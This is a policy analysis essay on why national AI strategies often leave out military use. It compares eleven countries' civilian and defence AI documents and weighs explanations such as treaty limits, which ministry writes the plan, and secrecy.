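# Why civilian AI strategies omit military use and what that omission costs

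## What a national AI strategy is and how defence can be missing from it

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence. Most deal with research, skills, economic growth and public services, and give little or no space to the armed forces, although armed forces now buy much of the same technology as everyone else. Some defence ministries publish their own AI plans, while others have none or keep them classified. Several AI laws, including the European Union's, also exempt military uses.

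### One model, two buyers

The French company Mistral AI makes language models, programs that read and write text, and has both military and civilian customers. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry awarded it a framework agreement, or umbrella contract. According to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), the agreement lets the forces use Mistral's models, software and services, and also covers affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. The ministry's defence AI agency oversees the agreement.

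On the civilian side, the French national research centre announced that Mistral is working with teams from the Paris public hospitals and several university laboratories to design a language model for health care (CNRS, 2024). Santé publique France, the public health agency, uses Mistral's chatbot, and one of the agency's data scientists says it speeds up writing analysis programs.

Suppose a Paris hospital and an army headquarters buy the same Mistral model, the hospital to summarise patient records and the headquarters to summarise field reports. Which government documents apply to each sale?

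Plenty of policies and rules apply to the hospital's use of AI. The national AI strategy probably lists health among the sectors where the government wants more AI. Data-protection law covers the patient records, and the EU's AI Act covers the system if it falls into one of the Act's regulated categories. The hospital group may also have its own rules, such as the Paris hospitals' AI charter.

The army's list is shorter and quite different. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies if the summaries feed into decisions about which targets to attack. The rest of the list is the contract and whatever the defence ministry has written. A British officer in the same position would have the Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on "ambitious, safe and responsible" use of AI, which comes with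 a set of ethical principles. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes the policy. In principle the national AI strategy applies to the army too, but if it has nothing on defence, it won't help the army.

Sales of this kind also happen outside France. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's internal AI platform, which serves 3 million civilian and military staff. Fortune (2026) reported the addition of both ChatGPT and a rival chatbot, Grok.

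### What kind of technology this is

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Governments have long experience of controlling older examples, such as machine tools. NATO (2021) counted AI among seven dual-use fields that matter for defence and called it the most pervasive of them. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) says that because AI is dual-use, advances in it affect both economic and military power. The likely military applications it lists include targeting, cyber operations, command and control, and faster decisions.

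Unlike a machine tool, Mistral's product needs little change from one customer to the next. It is a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o is used in both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot chat, according to the Paris hospitals' charter for their staff (AP-HP, 2025).

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) quotes at length a similar legal definition from the EU's AI Act. It adds that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on the model inherits them. This matters for the two sales because those systems presumably inherit some of the model's weaknesses too. If the model tends to invent details when its source text is sparse, the doctors and the officers may both run into the problem,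 and the two institutions may never tell each other about it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers need something easier to measure than "most capable", so California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. This is only a proxy, because training methods improve and a model below the threshold can still be among the best of its time. The threshold also excludes many models that armies might want. Schwab and colleagues put Mistral's models below it on published estimates, so a rule that borrowed California's threshold would cover neither of the French buyers' suppliers in this example.

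Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Mistral has released several such models. An army can therefore get one without a sale or a contract with its maker, and so can a neighbouring country's army. In that case there may be no procurement document.

### What counts as a national AI strategy

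Governments publish national AI strategies under various titles, including "action plan" and "policy framework". In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) count a document as a national AI strategy only if it is strictly about AI and covers the whole country. These conditions exclude digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector. Faveri and Bhasin therefore leave out the AI strategy of Canada's defence department and armed forces, because it covers only one sector.

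By the end of 2025, researchers had found national AI strategies in 95 countries. They coded 74 documents, excluding any that were not public or not in English and counting updated versions separately. Support for national AI research appears in 71 of them, and the ambition to become a leader in AI in 59. National security appears as a goal in 15, or about one in five.

The number of strategies with military goals may well be lower than 15, because national security is broader than defence and can include policing or counter-terrorism. The count would also miss a strategy that mentions the army in passing without making security a goal. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments may cover security in other documents. The count is good evidence of where governments write about defence, but rather weak evidence of how much thought they have given it.

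The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) advises states on arms control. Its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) found that most national AI policies exclude security and defence or barely mention them. Only a few had a section on the subject.

A defence AI strategy is a separate document on AI in the armed forces, usually from a defence ministry. Outsiders can't always tell whether a country has one, because a government can keep its strategy secret. UNIDIR advises governments to decide whether to publish at all, and raises the option of a public version alongside a fuller classified one. States also differ on what counts as defence. UNIDIR gives the example of counter-terrorism, which one state treats as defence and another as security.

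### The order in which the documents appeared

Canada's Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, announced on 30 March 2017 with $125 million for research and talent, is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy. In Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), ministers presented it as a matter of jobs and investment, with possible benefits "from agriculture to financial services", and did not mention defence. The later phase had a similar focus, with pillars for commercialization, standards, and talent and research, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page.

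At least one early strategy, China's, included the military. China published its plan on 20 July 2017, less than four months after the Canadian announcement. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls for military and civilian users to share AI platforms. This was part of military-civil fusion, China's policy of developing technology jointly for civilian and military use. Finland also produced a strategy that year, and countries began publishing them faster from 2019. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020.

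Separate defence documents mostly came later, though the US Department of Defense had already written an AI strategy in 2018. The British sequence is the easiest to follow:

- On 22 September 2021 the government published the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), the work of its business and digital departments and its Office for AI.
- On 21 October 2021 NATO defence ministers, Britain's among them, agreed the alliance's first AI strategy.
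- On 15 June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published its own, almost nine months after the civilian one.

NATO has since revised its text to take account of generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. A later United Nations document notes that more and more states have adopted dedicated strategies for AI in military and other security domains, so UNIDIR's 2024 account of how scarce such strategies were is probably somewhat out of date.

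### Four things that people run together

Someone who complains that defence is "missing" from a country's AI policy could mean any of four things. People confuse them partly because they often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Omission means that a national AI strategy contains little or nothing on military use. Canada's 2017 plan, which left the subject out, is a clear example. Canada had no AI statute from which to exempt the army and no defence AI strategy, and the research programme gave the defence department and the science agencies little to disagree about.

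A military exclusion is a clause that exempts military, defence or national-security uses from a law, treaty or mandate. The exclusion in the EU's AI Act applies in every member state, even one whose own AI strategy covers defence at length. An exclusion removes legal duties that would otherwise apply, whereas omitting defence from a strategy leaves military officers without guidance from that document.

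A government has a parallel defence strategy when it plans for military AI in a second document. In the foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the defence secretary described it as "a key element of the National AI Strategy". Britain's national plan therefore included defence, but in a separate document. This separation did not result from a legal exclusion of military use either, because Britain had no general AI law in 2022.

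In a coordination failure, agencies undermine each other's work. For example, a government might have a single AI strategy that covers both hospitals and the army, and laws that exempt neither. Its industry ministry wants to help local companies, so it pays a developer to release a model's weights. Its defence ministry buys the same model for a task that relies on adversaries being unable to study it. Each ministry could cite a paragraph of the strategy to support its decision.

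A strategy alone may not settle how work on AI is coordinated. The UK Ministry of Defence stated in its strategy that AI in defence has "no single overall owner", and it made two bodies, one for policy and one for research and technical issues, jointly responsible for keeping the effort coherent. That arrangement may work well, but it means coordination is a continuing job even inside one ministry with one plan, and the job gets bigger once health, industry and export officials are involved.

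Distinguishing the four is useful because their remedies differ. Ministers can add a chapter to a strategy fairly quickly. Removing an exclusion requires a legislature to act, or several governments if the clause is in a treaty. When agencies work at cross purposes, somebody with authority over all of them has to intervene.

### When a harm counts as a cost of omission

Here, a harm counts as a cost of omission only if a strategy that covered defence would more likely than not have prevented or reduced it. Armies will have trouble with AI whatever governments publish, so not every problem they have with it results from leaving defence out of the strategy.

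According to UNIDIR's guidelines, a strategy for security and defence can assign responsibilities, help agencies coordinate, direct money and staff, give the public enough information to exercise oversight, and prompt a government to identify risks and plan for them. UNIDIR expects these benefits from a well-made strategy, and many strategies will fall short. A strategy is also not normally a law, so it can't impose fines on companies or amend statutes.

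In the army headquarters example, the model might invent the position of a friendly unit in a summary. If nobody tested the model on military reports because no agency had the job, a strategy that assigned the job would probably have helped, so the harm counts as an effect of the omission. If the ministry already had a testing rule and the staff skipped it under pressure, another document would have changed little, so the harm doesn't count. The case is harder if the AI law requires testing for hospitals but exempts the army. The exemption then caused the harm. Someone could argue that a government that had planned for defence would have drafted the law differently, but that separate claim needs evidence about how the law was drafted.

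The effect of leaving defence out of a national AI strategy depends on whether the country has a separate defence strategy. If it has no plan for military AI anywhere, either a chapter in the national strategy or a separate defence strategy might have prevented the harm. If it already has a good defence strategy, the omission matters only to the extent that covering defence in the national strategy would have added something. That could be nothing, or it could be something specific, such as an instruction that civilian and military testers share what they learn about the same model.

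The most useful evidence would come from comparing governments whose AI strategies cover defence with governments whose strategies don't. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* contrasts the US AI Action Plan, which has specific recommendations on defence, with European strategy documents that lack them. If a problem appears in much the same form in Washington and in European capitals, omission is unlikely to be the main cause. The case for omission as the cause is stronger if the problem appears only where strategies leave out defence. Even then, a handful of comparisons can't prove much, because countries differ in many other ways, such as the size of their armed forces, whether they have home-grown AI companies, and how much they classify.

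## What national AI strategies say about defence

Asking the same four questions about each national AI plan helps show how often governments leave out defence. Does the plan mention defence? Does it give defence a task, a budget or a responsible ministry? Is there a separate defence AI strategy? If so, do the two documents refer to each other?

The table covers these questions for eleven countries, ordered roughly from the fullest treatment of defence to the thinnest. Most of the eleven are rich and have substantial armed forces, so they are probably more likely than the average country to have thought about military AI. Choosing which text to use for each country takes some judgement. Britain and China have each followed an older strategy with a newer plan of a different kind, so both have two rows. The United States also has two rows, and its August 2026 document is about technology in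 general. Israel has a national AI programme but no strategy document of the usual sort.

| Country and text | Is defence mentioned? | Task, budget or ministry for defence? | Separate defence AI strategy? | Do the two refer to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Yes, in its own section: the country "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" | Several tasks for the Pentagon, no budget | Yes (January 2026) | Indirectly: both rest on Executive Order 14179 |
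| United States: technology strategy (August 2026) | Yes: "deterring attack and prevailing in conflict" | Priorities, no budget | As above | Unclear; it accompanies the 2025 National Security Strategy |
| South Korea: AI action plan (December 2025) | Yes, as one of twelve strategic areas | Yes; the national AI committee has a defence and security group | Defence Innovation 4.0 (2023), a wider military reform built around AI | Unclear |
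| China: 2017 plan | Yes: "military-civilian integration in the AI domain" | Yes: AI for command decisions, simulation and equipment | None published | Not applicable |
| China: "AI Plus" policy (August 2025) | Not among its six areas | No headline task | None published | Not applicable |
| Israel: national AI programme | Yes, through its partners | The defence ministry's research directorate takes part | None published | Not applicable |
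| France: 2018 strategy | Yes: the preparatory report made defence and security one of four priority sectors | Left largely to the armed forces ministry | Yes (September 2019) | The 2019 document builds on the 2018 strategy |
| United Kingdom: 2021 strategy | Yes | The defence ministry was to write its own strategy | Yes (June 2022) | Yes, in both directions |
| United Kingdom: AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025) | No section on it | No headline task | As above | Unclear |
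| Canada: AI for All (June 2026) | Yes, in passing: investments "will also prioritize dual-use applications" | None for the armed forces | Yes (2024) | The national text doesn't name the military one |
| Germany: 2018 strategy, updated 2020 | Briefly | No headline task | An army concept paper (2019) | Unclear |
| Japan: AI Basic Plan (December 2025) | Not among its four basic policies | No headline task | Yes (July 2024) | Unclear |
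| Australia: National AI Plan (December 2025) | Not among its three goals | No headline task | A navy strategy (2020) | Unclear |
| India: 2018 strategy | Not among its five priority sectors | No headline task | None published; a Defence AI Council since 2019 | Not applicable |

An entry recording only that defence is not among a plan's goals or sectors is weaker evidence of omission than complete silence would be, because the plan may still mention the army without giving it anything to do. For the harm that omission might cause, whether a plan gives the army a task matters more than whether it mentions the army, since a passing mention doesn't require any official to test a model or share a finding.

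### The American texts, and a "glaring omission"

The United States is the clearest exception to the pattern. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents winning the AI race as both an economic and a national security imperative, as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported. The plan also includes a section on adopting AI in the Department of Defense, whereas plenty of governments use similar language without following it up. Under that section, the department is to identify the skills its staff need, set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and arrange priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

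Six months later the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had its own strategy. It aims to remove bureaucratic obstacles and bring frontier AI into every mission area, according to Prus's *U.S. Department of War launches AI Acceleration Strategy to fast-track military adoption*. The memorandum's opening, reproduced in WISPRO's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), quotes Executive Order 14179, which names "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" as the purposes of American AI dominance. The same order commissioned the Action Plan, so the civilian and military documents have at least that source in common.

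A summary of a strategy can leave out defence even when the strategy has a section on it. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described the plan to the House Science Committee. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that he reduced it to fewer obstacles to innovation, a dominant position in energy, and exports of American technology. None of these is specifically military. Perhaps Kratsios tailored the list to a science committee, or left defence to the department that was launching its own strategy that month. Anyone who knew the plan only from his summary would have classed it with the strategies that omit defence.

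The newest American text is the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published on 18 August 2026 as a companion to the 2025 National Security Strategy. Willrich (2026) notes in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* that it is the first document with that title since the Clinton administration's in 1995. It covers technology in general, so it isn't strictly a national AI strategy. AI and autonomy together make up one of its fifteen critical areas.

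The next day Defense One published Patrick Tucker's *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military, deterring China* (2026), with a summary line about a "glaring omission" in the strategy. The omission appears to be open-weight AI, and is almost certainly not military use. This is an inference from the keyword "open weight", one of the keywords Defense One filed the article under, but a fairly safe one. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reports that the strategy lists twelve subfields of AI and autonomy but doesn't mention open weights or open-source software development anywhere in its 24 pages. The gap would have stood out because the Action Plan a year earlier had a section encouraging open-weight models.

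The White House technology strategy does cover defence. Gertz (2026), in *White House Tech Strategy Lists Navy Submarines As Top Priority*, reports that it singles out submarines and national security space systems, and quotes its aim of an advantage in the technologies needed to deter attack and win wars. The strategy omits open-source AI, which has some bearing on defence and is among the matters that UNIDIR's guidelines say a defence AI strategy should address. But the gap may be temporary. According to The Next Web, the strategy describes its lists as incomplete, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy still owes a plan for AI.

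The strategy also leaves budgets to another document, even though it comes from the country that writes most openly about military AI. Carahsoft's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), a page by a company that sells software to government, describes the strategy as setting direction rather than budgets, with research priorities in a separate memorandum for the 2028 fiscal year.

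### Canada's one sentence

Canada is a good test of whether the omission is shrinking, because its first strategy, in 2017, did not mention defence and the government published a new one in June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy: AI for All* (Government of Canada, 2026) has fifty pages and six pillars. The minister's foreword begins with a cardiologist in Halifax who built a tool for diagnosing heart murmurs in newborns, then mentions farmers, manufacturers and miners.

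The main reference to defence comes after a list of five priority sectors: health, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. The government writes that investments in these sectors "will also prioritize dual-use applications" in view of Canada's security commitments and its recent Defence Industrial Strategy. This is a real change from 2017. A robotics company looking for federal money now has a reason to think about military customers. But the sentence doesn't specify which applications count, how much of the money they should get or who will check.

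The other references are scattered and brief:

- The entry on manufacturing and robotics gives competitiveness in "defence production" as one reason to invest in industrial AI.
- A passage on foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, warns that reliance on foreign ones could give outsiders leverage, "especially in sensitive government or defence applications".
- A list of foreign partnerships mentions joint work with Britain on "defence AI" and cooperation with Germany on aerospace and defence, among other subjects.

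Some of the strategy's commitments are related to defence but do not cover military use. The government promises to work with police, security and intelligence agencies on AI for cyber defence and threat detection, and with frontier AI companies to protect critical systems from national security threats. It also gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute $50 million to track risks and evaluate models. If the institute finds a fault in a model that the Canadian army also uses, nothing in the strategy requires it to tell the army, though it might do so anyway. The first round of AI "missions", a programme of large public-interest projects, provides $200 million for health, and later missions are planned for other priority sectors.

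The sharpest criticism of the strategy comes from Eom (2026), a researcher at the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, in *AI for All, Security for Whom?*. Eom argues that the strategy uses the vocabulary of a security document but has the structure of an industrial one. Eom counts a single sentence on defence, which is slightly unfair given the asides above, but the complaint is right in substance because the strategy has nothing on military intelligence and surveillance, electronic warfare or support for commanders' decisions. It does mention "autonomous systems", but as a way to move people and goods across a very large country. Eom also finds that no single body coordinates AI-related national security across the six pillars, and recommends creating one, along with a defence component explicitly linked to the Defence Industrial Strategy.

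The comparison with allies is one of two weaker parts of Eom's argument. Eom writes that strategies in the US, the UK, Australia and Japan treat military AI as a core pillar of national AI policy. The US strategy does, but the UK's 2021 strategy assigned the subject to the defence ministry, and its 2025 action plan has no section on it. Defence is not among the main goals of the Australian plan or the basic policies of the Japanese one. Eom may be thinking of those countries' defence documents, or of their security policy as a whole, but in that case Canada's defence documents should count as well.

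The suggestion that allies and rivals must guess what Canada intends is also weak, because Canada plans for military AI partly in public. The Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces published their first AI strategy in 2024, according to *Militarizing AI*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. In February 2026 the department followed with the Defence Industrial Strategy, in which AI is a critical part of the plans for dual-use technology, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026). But the national strategy doesn't refer to the 2024 document, so someone who reads all fifty pages won't learn that the armed forces have an AI strategy.

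### Countries that deal with defence elsewhere

Britain promised a defence AI strategy in its 2021 national strategy, and the Ministry of Defence linked the two when it published the defence strategy in 2022. The law firm McMillan lists the ministry's four objectives: to become "AI ready", to adopt AI at pace and scale, to strengthen the British defence and security AI industry, and to shape AI developments around the world in favour of security and democratic values. The last two overlap heavily with what a civilian ministry would want. A national strategy that ignored the defence ministry would therefore have left two parts of government working with the same companies and attending the same international meetings without a shared plan.

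The link between civilian and military AI policy has since weakened. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 contains fifty recommendations, largely about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services, which the government adopted as its programme. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 covered military AI and proposed a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons. Readers now need both documents, as well as the older pair, to understand British policy as a whole.

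France initially gave defence more prominence. In 2018, the mathematician and legislator Cédric Villani wrote a report for the government that made defence and security one of four priority sectors, alongside health, transport and the environment. The armed forces ministry wrote its own document in 2019 and now has a dedicated AI agency, which oversees the Mistral agreement. The second phase of the national strategy, from 2021, concentrated on training people and spreading AI through the economy.

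Japan's defence ministry published a basic policy on AI in July 2024 that set out seven areas for military use, including target detection, command and control, and logistics. The cabinet's AI Basic Plan followed in December 2025 with four basic policies: wider use of AI, stronger development, leadership in governance and the adaptation of society. Australia's navy has had a strategy for robotics, autonomous systems and AI since 2020, while the national plan is about capturing economic opportunities, spreading the benefits and keeping people safe. Germany's strategy mentions the armed forces only briefly, and the German army set out its own ideas in a 2019 concept paper.

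India's defence ministry built AI institutions without publishing a strategy. The government's 2018 plan chose health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport as its priority sectors. A defence task force reported the same year, and in 2019 the ministry created a Defence AI Council and a project agency with an annual budget. India therefore had a funded defence AI structure well before Canada had published anything on the subject, even though India's national plan appears to omit defence about as completely as any in the table.

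South Korea and Israel, by contrast, include defence in their civilian AI planning. The South Korean action plan of December 2025 makes defence one of twelve strategic areas, alongside industry and culture. In Israel, the defence ministry's research and development directorate belongs to the forum of agencies that runs the national AI programme. Membership may be more useful than a chapter on defence in a published strategy, because the officials who fund civilian research meet their military counterparts regularly. However, a researcher who searched published strategies for the word "defence" would tend to miss this arrangement.

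China seems to cover military AI less openly in its national plans than it once did. The 2017 plan had a separate heading for military-civil fusion in AI and called for AI to support command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation, and has no comparable heading. Chinese planners may have moved the subject into unpublished documents, or may regard the 2017 instructions as still in force, so the change doesn't show that the armed forces have lost interest.

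The armed forces of all eleven countries treat AI as a priority, whatever their national strategies contain, but their planning is often vague. As of late 2023 and early 2024, most militaries across 25 countries, from Estonia to Iran, described what they wanted from AI in generic terms, such as analysing more data or deciding faster than an opponent. Most hoped to do their existing work better, and few were exploring new kinds of mission. So a country with a separate defence AI document may still not have answered the practical questions that its civilian strategy skips.

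### What the counts can and can't show

Eleven countries are too few to show how common the omission is. UNIDIR made the broadest statement so far in 2024, when it reported that most national AI policies contain little or nothing on military use. It added that documents devoted specifically to military use were even rarer than those with a section on it. UNIDIR contrasted this with the UN Secretary-General's call in July 2023 for states to "urgently" develop national strategies on the responsible use of AI.

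UNIDIR states this finding in the introduction to a set of guidelines, without giving a number for "most" or listing the policies concerned. The guidelines drew on focus groups with states in March 2024 and comments from a round table of outside experts. These were sensible ways to find out what governments need help with, but not to count strategies. UNIDIR was also starting a programme to help states write defence AI strategies, so it had some reason to stress how few there were. Because it treats security and defence together, a plan with a chapter on policing might count as covering the subject even if it never mentions the army. A count of defence alone could well have found that more strategies left it out.

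The closest thing to a later count comes from Faveri and Bhasin, who found national security among the goals of about one in five strategies. This agrees with UNIDIR's "most", though the two measure different things. Faveri and Bhasin also pool documents from 2017 to 2025, so their count doesn't show a trend.

Counts of the countries that have a national AI strategy differ. Faveri and Bhasin counted 95 by the end of 2025. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) put the number at "over 60" in September 2026. A third team found 56 countries with what it considered a flagship strategy. The meaning of a statement such as "a fifth of countries cover national security" therefore depends on which countries are in the denominator.

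The 56 strategies were compared in *How countries write their AI futures*, an article by Antoine and Chalmers for the LSE Business Review. They founded x.Machina, an open database of AI policies, and took each country's most recent strategy from it. They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring doesn't depend on keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even when they use different terms. They used the themes to build two scales. One measures the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. The other measures how much a text stresses delivery, for example through public services and data infrastructure. Clustering the countries by their scores on all eight themes gave four groups.

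Defence was not one of the eight themes, so a long chapter on the army would affect a strategy's grouping only so far as it also dealt with something like data or jobs. The American Action Plan is grouped with the strategies of Belgium, Denmark and Bangladesh, and China's with those of Japan, India and Estonia. Antoine and Chalmers use these groupings to argue against the usual division of the world into American, European and Chinese models, and their argument is persuasive for the themes they chose. It's quite possible that a ninth theme, for defence, would have put the United States and Belgium in different groups. The analysis can't show whether it would have, and it isn't evidence that national strategies ignore the military.

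Antoine and Chalmers also point out that a country's position depends on which document is chosen to represent it, and this applies to the table above. They used the Action Plan for the United States, and observe that the thinner legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country somewhere else. Those recommendations to Congress included protecting children and dealing with the local effects of data centres. Anyone who treated them as the American strategy would get quite a different impression of how much the government writes about defence in its AI policy.

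Other comparisons also leave out defence. A study of 34 countries, which QUT's *Leveraging national AI strategies for business growth* summarises for companies, used six attributes, such as data management, capacity development and industry focus, but not defence. *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* combined a close reading of 31 strategies with topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts words into themes. The reading identified thirteen functions of the state, including national security. The subject therefore does appear when researchers include a category for it. The other studies omit it because their questions were mostly about economics and regulation.

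### Why absence from the record proves little

Schwab and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem in their August 2026 mapping of AI rules in twenty jurisdictions. They excluded every instrument on defence or national security, however large a part general-purpose AI played in it, even though defence was one of six factors in the composite score they used to check the spread of their sample. The sample includes nine of the eleven countries in the table. It omits the United States and China because the mapping covers only jurisdictions without a frontier developer.

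They give two reasons. Many of the AI laws they studied exempt military uses, so the rules for armed forces develop under a separate legal regime, and many of that regime's documents are unpublished. A researcher who finds no military rule on testing models can't tell from the public record whether no rule exists or whether there is one in a classified directive. Any count of defence instruments would therefore be too low by an unknown amount.

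The team left defence out deliberately because it had a strict standard for recording absence. It marked a civilian rule as a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every class of source for that country and checked the results with an outside expert, and no other instrument had turned up. If the search couldn't be completed, the entry was marked as uncertain. No researcher working from public sources could meet that standard for defence. As a result, one of the most detailed comparisons of AI rules in these countries covers only civilian governance and contains nothing about their armed forces. Readers could easily forget this, since the totals look complete.

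For one of the four questions, the argument carries over completely to national strategies. "None published" in the table does not mean "none", since China, India and Israel may all have detailed military plans that outsiders can't see. But a national strategy is by definition a public document, so anyone can establish that it contains nothing on the army, even if a classified plan exists. Civil servants, companies and legislators who work from the public text get no guidance about defence from it, although an official with the right clearance may get plenty from elsewhere.

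### How common omission is, and whether it is shrinking

Whether national AI strategies omit defence depends on how strictly one defines omission. Strategies that never mention defence seem fairly uncommon among the larger AI powers, and Canada's, which did not mention it in 2017, now does. More often, a strategy gives the armed forces no tasks. This is true of the latest texts from seven of the eleven countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Germany, India and Japan. France is a borderline case. The United States and South Korea are clear exceptions, and Israel is an exception because of its institutions. If Faveri and Bhasin's figure of one in five is any guide, the share of strategies without defence tasks is even higher among smaller countries, many of which have modest armed forces and perhaps less reason to write about them.

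Evidence is mixed on whether national AI strategies are omitting defence less. Canada's earlier strategy did not mention defence, while its newer one has a sentence and some passing references, and South Korea has made defence a strategic area. But the newest British and Chinese plans cover defence less than their predecessors did. These cases are too few to establish a trend, and there is no repeated count of how many strategies cover defence.

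The growth in separate defence documents is easier to see. Canada's and Japan's date from 2024, and the American one from January 2026. Governments seem to be closing the gap mainly by writing a separate defence document and leaving the civilian strategy unchanged. That can work well, as it did in Britain in 2021 and 2022, but it depends on officials reading both. Canada could have connected its two documents in June 2026, when the military one was already public, but its national strategy still doesn't name it.

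## Why governments leave defence out

Governments rarely explain why their national AI strategies assign no role to the armed forces. The reasons have to be inferred from treaties, diplomats' arguments in negotiations, and the pattern of which governments cover defence. Six explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Stated or inferred? | What we should see if it is right |
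|---|---|---|
| Legal competence: the body has no power over defence | Stated, in treaties and in the preamble to the EU's AI Act | International organisations leave defence out, while national governments include it |
| Ownership: an economy or digital ministry wrote the plan | Mostly inferred from who wrote each plan | Defence appears where security officials help with the writing |
| Secrecy: military plans are classified | Partly stated, in advice to governments | The countries with the most military AI publish the least about it |
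| Consensus: rivals must agree on an international text | Inferred from drafts and votes | Texts that leave out military use win wider agreement |
| Support for civilian AI among the public and researchers | Inferred | Defence is missing where opposition to military research is strong, and returns as it weakens |
| Freedom of action: armed forces want no new limits | Partly stated, by diplomats in negotiations | Governments resist binding rules but write freely about their military ambitions |

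A reason for exempting the army from a law might not explain why a strategy ignores the army, so each reason is worth checking against both cases.

### What the treaties allow

The European Union can act only where its member states have given it the power to. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect the essential functions of the state, and adds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The article doesn't mention defence, which comes under a different part of the treaty, on foreign and security policy. There, member states take most decisions unanimously and the EU can't pass legislation. The AI Act's preamble cites both parts of the treaty to justify exempting military systems. Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, similarly attributes the exemption to each state's sovereign right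 to protect its own security.

The Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation concerned mainly with human rights, excludes national defence from its scope altogether under Article 1(d) of its 1949 statute. This may be partly because two of the ten states that signed the statute, Ireland and Sweden, had stayed out of NATO, whose founding treaty was signed a month earlier. The Council's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence.

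The limits on the EU's role in defence are not absolute. In 2021 its Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by a former Slovenian soldier, that EU working-time law can cover some of a soldier's peacetime duties, though not operations or operational training. The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research under treaty articles on industry and research. Csernatoni cites the fund as evidence that member states can already cooperate on defence through the EU, and argues that the case for purely national control of military AI is weakening.

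The EU's limited legal competence over defence is also a poor explanation for why its earlier AI strategies left defence out. The European Commission can write about defence in a strategy even where it can't legislate on it. In April 2025 the Commission published a plan for making Europe an "AI continent", with objectives for computing power, data, adoption, skills and simpler compliance. Six months later its Apply AI Strategy made defence one of 11 flagship sectors, with plans for AI in command and control and for highly secure computing. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes this as a departure from the EU's usual separation of civilian and military AI. The treaties hadn't changed in the meantime, so they can't have been the only thing keeping defence out of earlier strategies.

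A lack of legal authority cannot explain why national governments leave defence out, because they have full power over their own armed forces. Canada's federal AI strategy is roughly the reverse of what the division of powers would predict. The constitution gives defence to the federal government and most of health care to the provinces, yet the strategy funds large health projects and gives the army no task.

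### Who writes the plan

Business and digital officials wrote Britain's 2021 strategy, and Canada's finance department announced Canada's 2017 strategy. Officials responsible for economic growth will tend to write about that, and may see the army as another ministry's business. The British government came close to saying so when its strategy left the defence ministry to write its own document. For other countries, this explanation is an inference from who wrote the strategy.

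The prediction holds up fairly well. Executive Order 14179 required the US president's national security adviser to help draft America's AI Action Plan, alongside the advisers on science and on AI and cryptocurrency, and the plan has a section on defence. South Korea's national AI committee has a defence group, and Israel's defence ministry helps run the national programme. In France, the report that made defence a priority sector came from a legislator working for the prime minister rather than from an economic ministry.

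Who writes a strategy doesn't always explain whether it covers defence. China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, issued both the 2017 plan, which has a heading on military-civil fusion, and the 2025 "AI Plus" policy, which has no such heading. Japan's cabinet includes the defence minister, yet it adopted an AI plan that doesn't include defence among its four basic policies. The Japanese case is a weaker exception because cabinets usually approve drafts that others wrote. The choice of authors may also follow from the decision to cover defence, since a government that already wants defence in its strategy will presumably invite security officials to help write it.

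### Secrecy and public opinion

Public evidence makes it hard to test whether governments leave defence out for reasons of secrecy. UNIDIR's advice to governments allows for classified strategies, and many of the rules that armed forces use are unpublished. But if secrecy were the main reason, the leading military powers should publish the least. China fits this prediction, but the United States, Britain and France do not.

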